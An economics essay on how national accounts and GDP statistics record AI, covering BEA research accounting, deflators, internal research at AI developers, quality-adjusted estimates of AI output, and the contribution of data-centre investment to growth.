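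Three economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, give an example in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025). A software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the finished program for $100. The customer's $100 counts as investment, and it equals the combined value added of the AI supplier ($25) and the software company ($75). Adding the AI fee to the price of the program would count the AI's work twice.

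An AI service that a business buys therefore raises GDP only if it leads to more final output. If the code generator lets the company's staff finish a second $100 program in the same time, GDP rises by $100. If it only replaces a freelance programmer who charged $25, GDP stays the same, at least until the freelancer finds other work.

The same AI system can enter GDP in different ways depending on who pays for it and why. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) gives these examples.

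| Use of AI or compute | Treatment in US GDP |
|---|---|
| A consumer subscribes to ChatGPT | Consumption |
| OpenAI trains a model on Amazon's chips | Investment, if OpenAI books the cost as research |
| A foreign firm uses a data centre in the United States | Exports |
| A car maker runs production lines with AI | Intermediate input, netted out |

Nobody knows how AI services divide between final and intermediate use. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share goes to final users, because few businesses outside the AI industry had adopted AI at the time. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, say that most AI production is an intermediate good. They may disagree partly because Carpinelli and colleagues count the compute that developers buy for research as final use. On either view, when an AI company moves chips from serving business customers to internal research,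 what the chips produce changes from an intermediate input to final investment.

### How research became an asset

Countries follow a common set of rules, the System of National Accounts (SNA), which international organisations revise every fifteen years or so. The 1993 edition made computer software an asset (van de Ven, 2022), and the 2008 edition did the same for research and development. Until then, statisticians treated a company's research spending like its electricity bill, as a cost of making that year's products.

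The United States adopted the change in 2013. *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2014) explains the reasoning. Like a machine, research lasts for years, can be used repeatedly to make other things, and gradually loses value. BEA began studying the question in the early 1990s and published its first experimental research account in 1994, so the reform took about two decades. Research accounted for 2.9% of GDP in the latest year covered by BEA's *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the US National Economic Accounts* (2020).

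The 2025 revision of the SNA adds a sub-category for AI within computer software, which countries can use to separate AI programs from other software (Strassner, *AI Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*). The revision also treats data as a produced asset. The 2008 rules already covered databases, but not the information in them (Singh, 2025).

These changes would help statisticians see how much a country spends on AI, but not how productive AI research has become. The revision still values in-house assets by adding up their costs, and recommends that countries apply this method more consistently. It also defines data as a record of observed phenomena, which seems to exclude synthetic data generated by a model, though the cost of producing such data could still count as part of a developer's research.

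BEA is preparing for the new rules but has not fully adopted them. Santiago Calderón's *Toward Economics Statistics On* (2026) estimates that measured US economic growth would have been 0.07 percentage points a year higher between 2002 and 2024 if BEA had counted data that companies produce for themselves as investment. BEA's supply and use tables, which track products through the economy, have no separate category for AI. Highfill and colleagues treat the research behind AI and the software containing it as assets, but don't regard AI itself as a type of asset.

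### From a company's books to real GDP

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research in a year, of which $8 billion goes to renting chips and $2 billion to paying staff. It sells nothing, and the chips are all in data centres in the United States.

Companies report their research spending from their own records in a National Science Foundation (NSF) survey, and BEA adjusts the answers to fit its definitions. For example, it replaces the depreciation that companies report with its own estimate of what their buildings and equipment contributed.

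Statisticians would prefer to value the research at a market price, but in-house research has none, so they use the sum of its costs. The research counts as own-account investment, worth $10 billion in this example.

Most of that value added arises at the cloud company that owns the chips, as the table shows. The table assumes that the cloud company spends $1 billion on electricity and other supplies, and that its suppliers buy nothing from anyone else.

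| Producer | Output | Intermediate inputs | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $10 billion of research | $8 billion of rented compute | $2 billion |
| Cloud company | $8 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion |
| Power company and other suppliers | $1 billion | none | $1 billion |
| Total | | | $10 billion |

Under the rules before 2013, the developer's output would have been zero and its value added would have been −$8 billion. This would have cancelled out the value added of the cloud company and its suppliers, so the research would have added nothing to GDP. Under today's rules, if the data centres were abroad, the $8 billion would be an import and the research would add only $2 billion to US GDP.

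Chips lose value as they age, and a cloud company has to charge enough rent to replace them. GDP is calculated before subtracting depreciation, so it includes that part of the rent. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, so BEA adds an estimate of "capital services", which includes depreciation, to the cost of the research (*Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts*, 2021). Whether a developer rents or owns its chips should therefore make little difference to the total.

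Finished research also loses value. Crawford and colleagues list annual depreciation rates of 22% for software publishers and 36% for companies that design computer systems, based on how quickly research stops contributing to profits. Even at 36%, about two-fifths of the value remains after two years, which seems high for AI models that competitors can overtake within months. But this depreciation reduces net domestic product, a less widely used measure, not GDP.

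The last step is to remove the effect of inflation, and most of a rise in research productivity goes unrecorded at this step. Statisticians divide the $10 billion by a deflator, but they can't observe the price of in-house research, so BEA builds an index from the prices of what researchers use, such as labour and materials. By itself, this index would treat the same staff and equipment as producing the same amount of research every year. BEA therefore reduces the index's growth by the growth of multifactor productivity, which is the output that the whole private economy (apart from farming) gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

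If input prices rise by 3% and productivity across the economy rises by 1%, the measured price of research rises by 2%. A laboratory that became five times as productive would get the same one-point adjustment as one that had not improved. For software publishers, BEA combines a cost index with the price of packaged software, which may reflect some progress in the industry's products. But a falling price for ordinary software is a poor measure of what an AI company's researchers achieved in the same year.

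The deflator can also make research appear to grow when it has not. If chip rents rose by 30%, the developer in the example would pay $2.4 billion more for the same chips. With the official price of research up only 2%, the statistics would show about 22% more real research, even if the developer had the same staff and achieved no more than before.

For an earlier experimental account, BEA instead calculated the price of research from the prices of products made by industries that do a lot of research. That index fell on average, while the cost-based index now in use rises by about 2% a year, so the choice of method matters a great deal. But the alternative requires product prices, and there are none for the models a developer keeps to itself.

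### Ten billion dollars in two successive years

Now suppose the same developer spends another $10 billion the following year on the same chips and staff, but its models make research five times as productive. It could continue to use everything for research, or use the same compute to serve customers. To keep the comparison simple, assume that the models have improved just as much at customers' work, productivity across the economy grows by 1%, and the developer charges customers $10 billion in total, which just covers its costs.

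If the developer keeps the work in-house, its investment is again $10 billion. The official price of research falls by 1%, so measured real research rises from $10 billion to $10.1 billion, although the developer has done $50 billion worth of research at first-year prices.

If the company sells to businesses, the research investment no longer counts in GDP, and the $10 billion of sales is an intermediate input. The effect on GDP then depends on how the buyers use the AI. If they only replace staff and produce nothing extra, GDP is $10 billion lower than in the first year until the replaced staff find other work. If they use the AI to produce an extra $50 billion of final goods, GDP is $40 billion higher. To record that gain, statisticians need to measure the final goods correctly, but they don't need to know how much the AI improved.

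If the company sells to consumers, the $10 billion counts directly as consumption. If the price index reflects that a dollar now buys five times as much AI, real consumption of AI is $50 billion at first-year prices. Otherwise, it is $10 billion. Such improvements are hard to measure.

| Second-year use | Included in GDP at current prices | Change in real GDP from the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Research inside the company | $10 billion of investment | +$0.1 billion |
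| Sales to businesses | Whatever extra final goods the buyers produce | −$10 billion if they produce none, +$40 billion if they produce $50 billion |
| Sales to consumers | $10 billion of consumption | None if the price index misses the improvement, +$40 billion if it registers all of it |

The changes in the last column are at first-year prices. BEA's published growth rates also use second-year prices, at which the improved AI is much cheaper, so the largest gain from sales to consumers would appear as roughly $20 billion.

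When a developer moves chips from serving customers to internal research, GDP doesn't necessarily fall, and could even rise if the customers were getting little from the AI. But GDP misses the gain in research productivity because internal research involves no sale that could reveal it, whereas useful AI sold to businesses should eventually lead to more or cheaper final products.

The missing amount has probably been small so far. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies that the company's software was improving about 2.4 times as fast as it would have without AI. Even if all of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026 had gone to research, counting that gain in full would have added about $14 billion, or less than 0.2% of US GDP for the quarter.

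The error could become much larger. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that training and research in the United States used about $110 billion of compute in 2025, assuming that half of all AI compute went to those uses. If all of that research became five times as productive in one year, the gain at first-year prices would be $440 billion, about 1.4% of US GDP. That would be a large error in an annual growth rate, but far less than a doubling of output. The $440 billion figure probably overstates the economic value of the extra research, because good ideas become harder to find.

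### Should GDP include more?

One can reasonably argue that nothing is missing from the national accounts. People don't consume research directly, and an internal model that never leads to a product may never benefit anyone outside the company. If it leads to better products, GDP will rise when people buy them. Korinek and McKelvey, who want new statistics for AI, accept that GDP has accurately reflected human welfare so far, because AI has improved welfare only modestly.

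Statisticians treat other research the same way. Suppose a drug company spends $1 billion developing a medicine that will earn $50 billion. Statisticians count the $1 billion as investment while the research is under way, and count the medicine as companies produce and sell it. They don't add $49 billion on the day a trial succeeds. Outsiders can also check costs. If statisticians instead used a developer's own estimate of what its secret model was worth, an optimistic estimate from a company that might be trying to raise money could inflate GDP.

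GDP includes some things before people can benefit from them. It counts a factory before the factory makes anything, and since 2013 it has counted research before the research leads to a product. If a company does five times as much useful research on the same budget, that is a real increase in production, even if nobody can buy the results yet. Statisticians therefore have to estimate how the quantity of research changes. BEA adjusts for productivity, but it has to use a figure for the whole economy because it has no good measure for research.

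BEA already values some other assets by what they are likely to earn. For films, books and music, it estimates future revenue, subtracts the cost of selling the work, and discounts the result at 7% a year. This method might better measure what a successful AI model was worth, but the value would appear in the accounts later, because BEA records all of it in the year of release. A model that a developer used internally for two years would add nothing until it went on sale, whereas the present method counts its cost from the start.

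The argument that nothing is missing is therefore strong if the question is how much people can consume, but it doesn't make GDP a good warning of takeoff. Little is lost if GDP reflects the discovery of an ordinary medicine only when patients start to buy the drug. During a similar delay, an AI developer could build several generations of models, even if GDP remained quite an accurate measure of living standards throughout.

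### Surveys, accounts and delays

Even the cost of internal research may not be counted in GDP in full or on time, depending largely on how companies keep their books. Carpinelli and colleagues note that compute bought for research counts as investment only if the buyer records it as research. If a developer put the cost of running its research agents under general computing expenses, statisticians could mistake it for an intermediate input and leave it out of GDP.

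Brookings' *Counting AI* argues that national accounts still treat many AI models, datasets and other tools that companies build for themselves as ordinary operating costs, even though the formal rules count in-house software and research as investment. This criticism is most convincing for a bank or retailer whose staff build AI tools as part of their normal jobs. It is less convincing for a frontier developer, which has a large research budget and good reasons to report it separately.

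An internal model is also hard to classify because it can be both research and software. BEA counts developing software as research if the company will sell copies, but it puts software for the company's own use in a separate category. It estimates that category mainly from the wages of programmers and systems analysts. It assumes they spend half their time creating new software, then adds other costs in proportions typical of their industry.

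This method suits a company whose main expense is programmers. If a developer paid its programmers $1 billion, BEA would start with $500 million. If typical additions doubled that, the estimate would be $1 billion, even if the developer had also rented $8 billion worth of chips to train the model. BEA estimates the contribution of a company's own equipment separately, but that wouldn't cover rented chips. It is unclear how BEA would classify a model that was never for sale. If it counted as research, the NSF survey should capture its full cost, but if it counted as in-house software, GDP might include only a fraction of what the developer spent.

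The surveys also provide little data on AI. The NSF first asked businesses about AI research in 2019, when 2,590 companies reported spending money on it, but Highfill and colleagues say it has not asked such questions consistently since. They add that new survey questions would take many years to produce usable statistics. In June 2026, BEA's director still described statistical agencies as grappling with how to measure AI (Arora 2026).

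BEA also has no data on business research when it first estimates each quarter's GDP, so its staff extend recent figures by judgement, which its manual calls a "judgmental trend". The second and third estimates use quarterly reports from publicly traded companies and sales figures from firms that provide research services. BEA publishes one quarterly total for all business research, so even a sharp rise in research spending at AI developers would be mixed with research spending on medicines, cars and aircraft.

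Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026, and OpenAI's figures for 2025 became public through a leak. While a developer is private, BEA's quarterly method in effect has to assume that its research grows as fast as listed companies' research, although Anthropic's compute spending was roughly quadrupling each year. The NSF survey covers private companies, but BEA still uses listed companies' accounts for the most recent full year, so survey results for 2026 would probably not enter GDP until 2028, after the takeoff in *AI 2027* is over.

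## Estimates of AI output that adjust for quality

In a paper published by the Bank of Canada in June 2026, Korinek and McKelvey start from electricity data instead of waiting for company surveys. They estimate how much AI computing the United States does, what it would cost to rent, and how much more each dollar buys from year to year. By this measure, American AI output rose more than twentyfold in 2025, while GDP grew at an ordinary rate.

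### From electricity to spending

For a given mix of chips, the amount of computing rises with the electricity that data centres use. Korinek and McKelvey take projections of that electricity use and divide it among types of chip, based on how common each type is and how much power it draws. This gives the number of hours each type ran. They multiply those hours by the lowest rental price they could find for that type, because large developers usually buy through long private contracts.

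Some of the electricity goes to cooling and other overheads. American data centres built for AI used 1.14 units of electricity in 2023 for every unit that reached the computing equipment, according to a government report that Epoch AI cites. If such a site uses 114 megawatt-hours, 100 reach the equipment, which is enough for 100,000 chip-hours if each chip and its share of the server draw one kilowatt. At $2 an hour, those chip-hours are worth $200,000.

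| Year | Spending on AI compute | Compute, in H100 chips | Spending per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $36.9 billion | 1.09 million | $33,900 |
| 2024 | $90.5 billion | 3.41 million | $26,500 |
| 2025 | $219.2 billion | 10.7 million | $20,500 |

The last column falls because newer chips do more computing for each dollar of rent. The method holds the price of each type of chip constant, so it would have understated spending in early 2026, when rents rose sharply. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales. In this estimate, spending grew by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025, compared with 145% and 142% in the table. They consider the two methods consistent after allowing for the difference in geography, but the 2024 growth rates differ widely.

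An estimate based on electricity has a large advantage for detecting internal research because it includes chips that serve free users and chips used only inside the company, so a developer that stopped selling would still be counted.

### Two price adjustments

Korinek and McKelvey assume that the country's AI compute is split equally between research and serving customers, because almost no data exist on the actual split. They then use a different deflator for each half.

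For inference, Korinek and McKelvey use OpenRouter prices from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. The data group models into tiers by benchmark scores and record the lowest price in each tier. Korinek and McKelvey combine the tiers into a Fisher index, which measures each month's price change as the geometric mean of two calculations, one weighted by the earlier month's quantities and the other by the later month's. A new tier enters the index a month after it first appears, so its arrival doesn't count as a price change.

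The index falls 97% a year, so the same money buys about 35 times as many tokens at the same level of ability. But models' answers to the same questions also become about 2.2 times as long each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives 16, so the price of inference output falls by about 94% a year.

The deflator for research comes from a 2024 study of language models, which found that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. A given amount of compute therefore does almost three times as much training as it did the year before.

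In 2025, spending on inference rose 2.4-fold, and each dollar bought about 16 times as much, so inference output rose about 39-fold. Research compute rose 3.1-fold and became 2.8 times as effective, so research output rose about ninefold. Averaging the two growth rates, 3,754% and 788%, gives growth of 2,271% in overall AI production. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey point out that better algorithms contributed most. Inference output, for example, rose about 12 times as much as the compute that produced it.

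The research deflator assumes that algorithms keep improving at their historical pace. If every developer's software improved 2.4 times as fast as normal, as METR's estimate implies for Anthropic, the compute needed for a given result would fall by more than 90% a year instead of by two-thirds. Research output would then rise about 40-fold on the same growth in chips, but the index would show only a ninefold rise until someone re-estimated the pace of progress. It would therefore miss the acceleration that matters most for takeoff.

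### AI as an island

Korinek and McKelvey calculate what they call AI GDP by imagining that every AI data centre and research laboratory is on an island that trades with the human economy. The island imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. Its GDP is the value of its final products minus its imports. Chips and buildings also come from outside, but they count as both investment and imports, so they cancel out.

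Training a model counts as investment in "model capital", much as official statistics treat other research. When AI helps to develop AI, nobody in the human economy buys that work, and its value is already included in the investment in models. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the industry that produces AI from the industries that use it. In the paper's model, using AI to make AI lowers the price of AI, but productivity rises broadly only when other industries use it.

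Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI services revenue is 1.5 times the cost of inference, and that the labour needed to provide those services costs 10% as much as inference. The first column of figures below gives their result for 2025, and the other two show that result recalculated for different splits of the same compute.

| 2025, in billions of dollars | Half of compute for research | 70% for research | All for research |
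|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | 109.6 | 153.4 | 219.2 |
| AI services revenue | 164.4 | 98.6 | 0 |
| Electricity | −11.9 | −11.9 | −11.9 |
| Labour | −11.3 | −7.0 | −0.4 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.7** | **233.2** | **206.9** |
| Growth in quality-adjusted production | 2,271% | 1,678% | 788% |

A research share of 70% is close to OpenAI's in 2024 and above Anthropic's in 2025. It lowers AI GDP by only 7%, because each dollar of compute adds $1.40 when it serves customers and $1 when it does research. Even if the island exported nothing and used all its compute for research, its GDP would be only about 17% lower. The dollar total therefore depends fairly little on the assumed split, but it would also barely change if companies moved many chips from serving customers to research.

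Quality-adjusted growth depends much more on the split between research and inference. It falls when research gets a larger share because the research deflator assumes slower improvement than the inference deflator. A wholesale move into research would therefore look like a slowdown in AI output, possibly while AI was improving fastest.

The estimates change even more if the split between research and inference shifts during the period. If the research share for the whole country had fallen from 74% in 2024 to 50% in 2025, roughly as OpenAI's did, inference spending would have risen 4.7-fold in 2025 instead of 2.4-fold, and adjusted inference output would have risen about 74-fold instead of 39-fold.

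### How much growth GDP could be missing

Adjusted for quality, AI GDP grew by about 2,600% in each of 2024 and 2025. It grew slightly faster than AI production because the island's imports grew more slowly than its output. At 2023 prices, AI GDP rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, about the size of the American economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the $31 trillion measures the quantity of computing work and is a poor guide to its value.

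Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an upper bound on the effect on American GDP. If every improvement in AI had passed straight into final goods and services, real growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025.

A simple calculation gives a similar figure for 2025. By their estimates, AI services were worth about 0.23% of US GDP in 2024. A 39-fold increase in quantity adds almost 9% to GDP at 2024 prices but only about 0.5% at 2025's much lower prices. Official growth rates use the geometric mean of the two, which is about 4.5%. When a price falls this fast, a single growth rate is not very informative because the result depends so heavily on which year's prices are used.

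Nobody knows how much final output a given amount of inference produces. An accountant whose AI model becomes 16 times better value for money doesn't produce 16 times as many accounts. If the accountant does produce more, official statistics should pick up at least some of the increase. For these reasons, Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that mismeasurement of AI currently makes a material difference to headline GDP, but they are concerned that it could later.

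Even the upper bound would have added only about one percentage point to world growth in 2025, far too little to change the result of the output-doubling test. For the unmeasured version of the scenario, Korinek and McKelvey provide good evidence that quality-adjusted AI output is growing much faster than the official figures, but not good evidence that it is large relative to the whole economy.

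### How quickly AI gets cheaper

Most of the 2,271% comes from the inference deflator, and other researchers have found much slower price declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) matched 21,024 list prices with a measure of ability based on 4,605 benchmark scores, then estimated a hedonic index, which uses a regression to separate changes in price from changes in quality. Statistical agencies already make hedonic adjustments for some products, such as computers, whose official consumer price fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018 (Conversable Economist, *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?*, 2026). A machine with the features of a typical 2005 computer would have cost three-quarters less by 2018, although shoppers did not actually pay that much less.

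Zhu's index fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The table compares this with other estimates, including two that Zhu reviews, from Epoch AI and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

| Estimate | Prices it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model in each tier, adjusted for longer answers | 94% |
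| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Cheapest way to reach a given level of performance | about 92% |
| OECD, March 2023 to January 2025 | Text, image and other models, adjusted for quality | about 58% |
| Zhu, January 2025 to July 2026 | Text and code models, adjusted for ability | about 40% |
| Same-model comparison, same months | Each model's own list price | 7% |

The bottom row shows the result of comparing the price of the same product from month to month, which is how the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats software in its consumer price index. AI developers seldom cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and this method misses the improvement. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains that no agency yet collects prices specifically for AI products, so statisticians would probably have to rely on private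 data.

Zhu's index shows a smaller price decline than Korinek and McKelvey's 94%, partly because it covers all models on sale, while theirs follows only the cheapest in each tier. The cheapest are often open models, which Demirer and colleagues found to be about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark scores. But open models made up only 25% to 45% of the tokens used on OpenRouter in 2025. Customers who pay ten times as much for the same score presumably get something that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability. The 94% therefore probably overstates how quickly the typical customer's costs fell.

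However, when Zhu weighted the index by tokens for 56 models with usage data in 2025, it fell by about 95% a year, close to Korinek and McKelvey's figure. That result covers a small part of the market for one year.

The choice greatly affects the GDP estimate. Zhu's main index fell by about 56% during 2025. If the price of inference fell by that much, AI services grew about fivefold in 2025 instead of 39-fold, and the simple calculation above gives 0.7% of GDP instead of 4.5%. Zhu found no further fall between January and July 2026, so even this slower decline may not have continued.

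### Whether better scores are worth more

All of these adjustments assume that benchmarks measure ability on a meaningful scale. Zhu used ten benchmarks to link older and newer models. One test could check nine of them, and it found that six worked differently for models released in different years. A likely reason is that newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of models but cut the estimated annual fall in price from 40% to 29%, because a price index depends on how far apart models are in ability as well as on their order. Brookings suggests using benchmark scores to adjust official software prices, and the adjusted prices would have the same weakness.

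Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not show how much that ability is worth. Conversable Economist notes that extra speed and power may be valuable only up to a point. Usage on OpenRouter partly supports this. In late 2025, people who bought AI for translation used much less capable models than programmers did, and at least 90% of all tokens came from models well below the best available.

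However, the average price per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, even though customers could have bought the previous year's ability for far less. Many chose better models instead of saving the money, so the improvements must have been worth something to them, though probably much less than a 16-fold increase.

### Why AI might differ from earlier technologies

Economists had a similar argument about computers and the internet. Korinek and McKelvey cite studies from 2016 and 2017 that tested whether unmeasured digital goods could explain the slowdown in productivity growth. The studies found real measurement errors, but these were too small to explain the slowdown and didn't match its pattern across countries.

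Korinek and McKelvey reply that earlier technologies complemented human labour. A faster chip was useful only if people had the time and attention to use it, which limited both its benefits and the possible error in GDP. AI may replace people, which would remove that limit. Customers would then compare the price of AI with a worker's wages instead of with the price of last year's AI. The price might stop falling so quickly, and growth in AI production could pass much more directly into GDP.

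This reply gives a good reason to start collecting better data, but it does not show that GDP is wrong today. If AI did replace labour on a large scale, people would have far more goods and services to buy, and ordinary statistics would probably include much of the increase. The reply applies sooner to AI research, where AI can replace labour without producing anything for consumers.

Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, a company with an interest in how important AI looks. The newsletter Import AI says most of the research predates that job.

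### "Dark output"

SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* (May 2026) makes a separate argument about customers. It defines "dark output" as valuable work done with AI that the statistics miss or badly distort, and describes two kinds.

In the first kind, AI replaces paid work. A simple will that once cost $400 now costs $150 from a lawyer, or about 50 cents from an AI model. Statisticians have no unit of legal service to count, so they estimate output by dividing lawyers' receipts by a price index. If clients switch to AI, those receipts fall, while the price of the remaining, harder cases may rise. Measured legal output then falls even though people have just as many wills.

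SemiAnalysis also gives the example of a company that stops buying a $10,000 human resources service and does the work itself with $10 of AI. It concludes that GDP falls by $9,990. This is wrong if the company's own sales stay the same, because the service was an intermediate input. The supplier's value added falls by $10,000, but the company's rises by $9,990 and the AI developer's by $10. The argument works much better for households, whose purchases are final consumption.

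The second kind is work that nobody would have paid a person to do. If a literature review costs $2 instead of $2,000, a researcher might order one before every project. GDP includes the $2 paid for each review. Each may be worth more than that, but valuing it at $2,000 would repeat the mistake of valuing today's AI at 2023 prices.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Americans earn about $1.5 trillion from tasks that current AI could substantially assist with or take over. It describes this as exposed labour, not missing output, and says most of its evidence shows AI helping workers instead of replacing them. It also notes that 37% of Claude's tokens went to computing and mathematics while software investment stayed on its earlier trend, which it presents as a possible sign of the second kind of dark output. The same pattern would appear if the extra code was worth very little.

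Researchers can investigate dark output by asking customers how much they value AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* uses surveys of up to 2,000 Americans to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between the most people would pay for AI and what they actually pay. This method cannot value a model that only its developer uses.

Dark output also differs from internal research in that it tends to grow with a developer's sales, because it depends on people using the developer's models. Internal research brings in no sales. If a developer withheld its best model, dark output would be smaller than if it sold the model, because customers could not use it for unpaid work.

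## Data-centre spending as the visible trace of internal research

A developer that keeps a model secret still needs chips to run it, and somebody has to buy those chips and build a place to put them. National accounts count the building, the power equipment and the servers as investment when companies put them in place, whether the servers are later used to serve customers or to run experiments for the developer's own staff. If secret research needed many more chips, the spending on them would appear in the investment figures even if no customer ever used the resulting model.

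Servers also add to GDP once they are running. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the land, building and cooling. Major cloud companies list such a rack for rent at $6.6–10.1 million a year, which is more than it costs to install. If a developer rents the rack and books the cost as research, the rent also enters GDP as investment. GDP can include both the rack and the rent without double counting, because the economy first produces the rack and then uses it to produce computing. Large developers usually negotiate lower prices, but their rent is still substantial compared with the cost of installing the rack.

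### The size of the boom

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year, nearly three times their 2024 total of about $250 billion. Microsoft recently cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

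Epoch AI found that capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and early 2026, and projected that it would exceed $1 trillion in 2027.

Official American data show the same boom. Spending on data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, up 94% in a year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026). Peck's *Data center boom stays red-hot* (2026) shows that it has exceeded spending on offices since April 2025. But data centres still account for only about 5% of American construction spending. The U.S. Census Bureau put the total at an annual rate of $2,186 billion in September, down 2.7% from a year earlier.

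Most of the money goes into equipment. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, and investment in software at 9.6%, according to first estimates in Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised estimated GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the revision to AI construction, software and consumer spending.

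None of these series measures AI alone. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve economists, points out that company totals include other kinds of spending. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, much of which is warehouses. Company totals also leave out much of the data-centre capacity that the companies lease, and they cover the whole world, while the official series cover only the United States. The official figure for computers includes ordinary office machines.

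### From spending to growth

The contribution of AI investment to a country's growth is the change in spending minus the change in imports, divided by GDP:

contribution = (change in investment − change in imports) ÷ GDP.

Statisticians subtract imports because investment includes goods made abroad. When an American company buys a $1 million server from Mexico, investment and imports each rise by $1 million, so American GDP doesn't change. Mexico's GDP rises by the part of the server's value that was produced there.

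Suppose companies spend $100 billion more on American data centres this year than last year, and 60% of the extra spending goes on imports. American GDP is about $32 trillion.

| | Change | Effect on GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | +$100 billion | +0.31 percentage points |
| Imports | $60 billion more, subtracted | −0.19 points |
| Contribution | +$40 billion | +0.13 points (rounded) |

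Only the increase in spending contributes to growth. If companies spend the same amount the next year, the contribution is zero, even though they install just as many servers. Adding a percentage point to American growth this way would take an extra $800 billion of spending in a single year, more than the four companies plan to spend in all of 2026.

Christiano's output-doubling test uses world output. One country's imports are another's exports, so no import correction is needed and the whole $100 billion counts, but that is less than 0.1% of world output. The four companies' capital spending rose by an average of about $240 billion a year between 2024 and 2026. Even if all of that increase had gone on AI and none of it had covered higher prices, it would have added at most a quarter of a percentage point a year to world growth.

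### Why estimates of AI's contribution disagree

Economists' estimates of AI investment's share of recent American growth range from nearly all of it to below zero. According to Gizmodo, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, put the contribution of AI-related investment in the same period at 1.3 percentage points, with no mention of imports. In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, Patro and Rubinton (2026) also found a significant contribution in the first nine months of 2025. Gizmodo reports that the bank's estimate for the third quarter was 39% of growth.

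Estimates that subtract imports are much lower. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs' chief economist, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to American growth in 2025. TD Securities found, in an analysis quoted in TMGM's *US GDP*, that AI lowered growth in the last quarter of that year. The table includes the Federal Reserve economists' results, from Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), and two further estimates from Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* and Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

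| Period | Estimate by | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | Over 1 point | Almost 0.3 points |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | Not stated | 0.6 points |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | Not stated | 0.2 points |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
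| Fourth quarter of 2025 | TD Securities | Not stated | About −0.6 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | About 1.2 points | 0.73 points |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | 44–50% of growth | 36% of growth |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Econbrowser | About equal to the effect of imports | About zero |

Imports explain much of the disagreement. AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by the economist Michael Waugh that Axios cites. Soto and colleagues' estimates for the two quarters were within half a point of each other before subtracting imports, but one was five times the other afterward.

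AI's share of growth can also be large because total growth is small. In the figures Carpinelli and colleagues used, GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at 3.8% in the second, an average of 1.6%. Furman's 92% of that is about 1.5 percentage points. The government has since revised growth in those quarters to 0.1% and 4%, according to Brown's chart. If AI's contribution was still 1.5 points, its share of growth was about 72%.

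Economists also differ on which categories of spending to count as AI investment. Furman's calculation covers all information-processing equipment, which Knightley thinks is too broad because it includes medical instruments and photocopiers. According to the Richmond Fed, the St. Louis researchers count research and development as well. Soto and colleagues leave research out but include power facilities, some of which serve factories and homes. All of these estimates include at least some ordinary spending on computers and software as AI investment.

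Timing probably explains some of the swings between quarters. If a server reaches an American port in December and a company installs it in February, subtracting the import lowers the fourth-quarter estimate, and the investment raises the first-quarter estimate. GDP itself doesn't fall in December, because the server counts as inventory until the company installs it. An estimate that leaves out inventories can therefore be negative even when AI hasn't reduced GDP.

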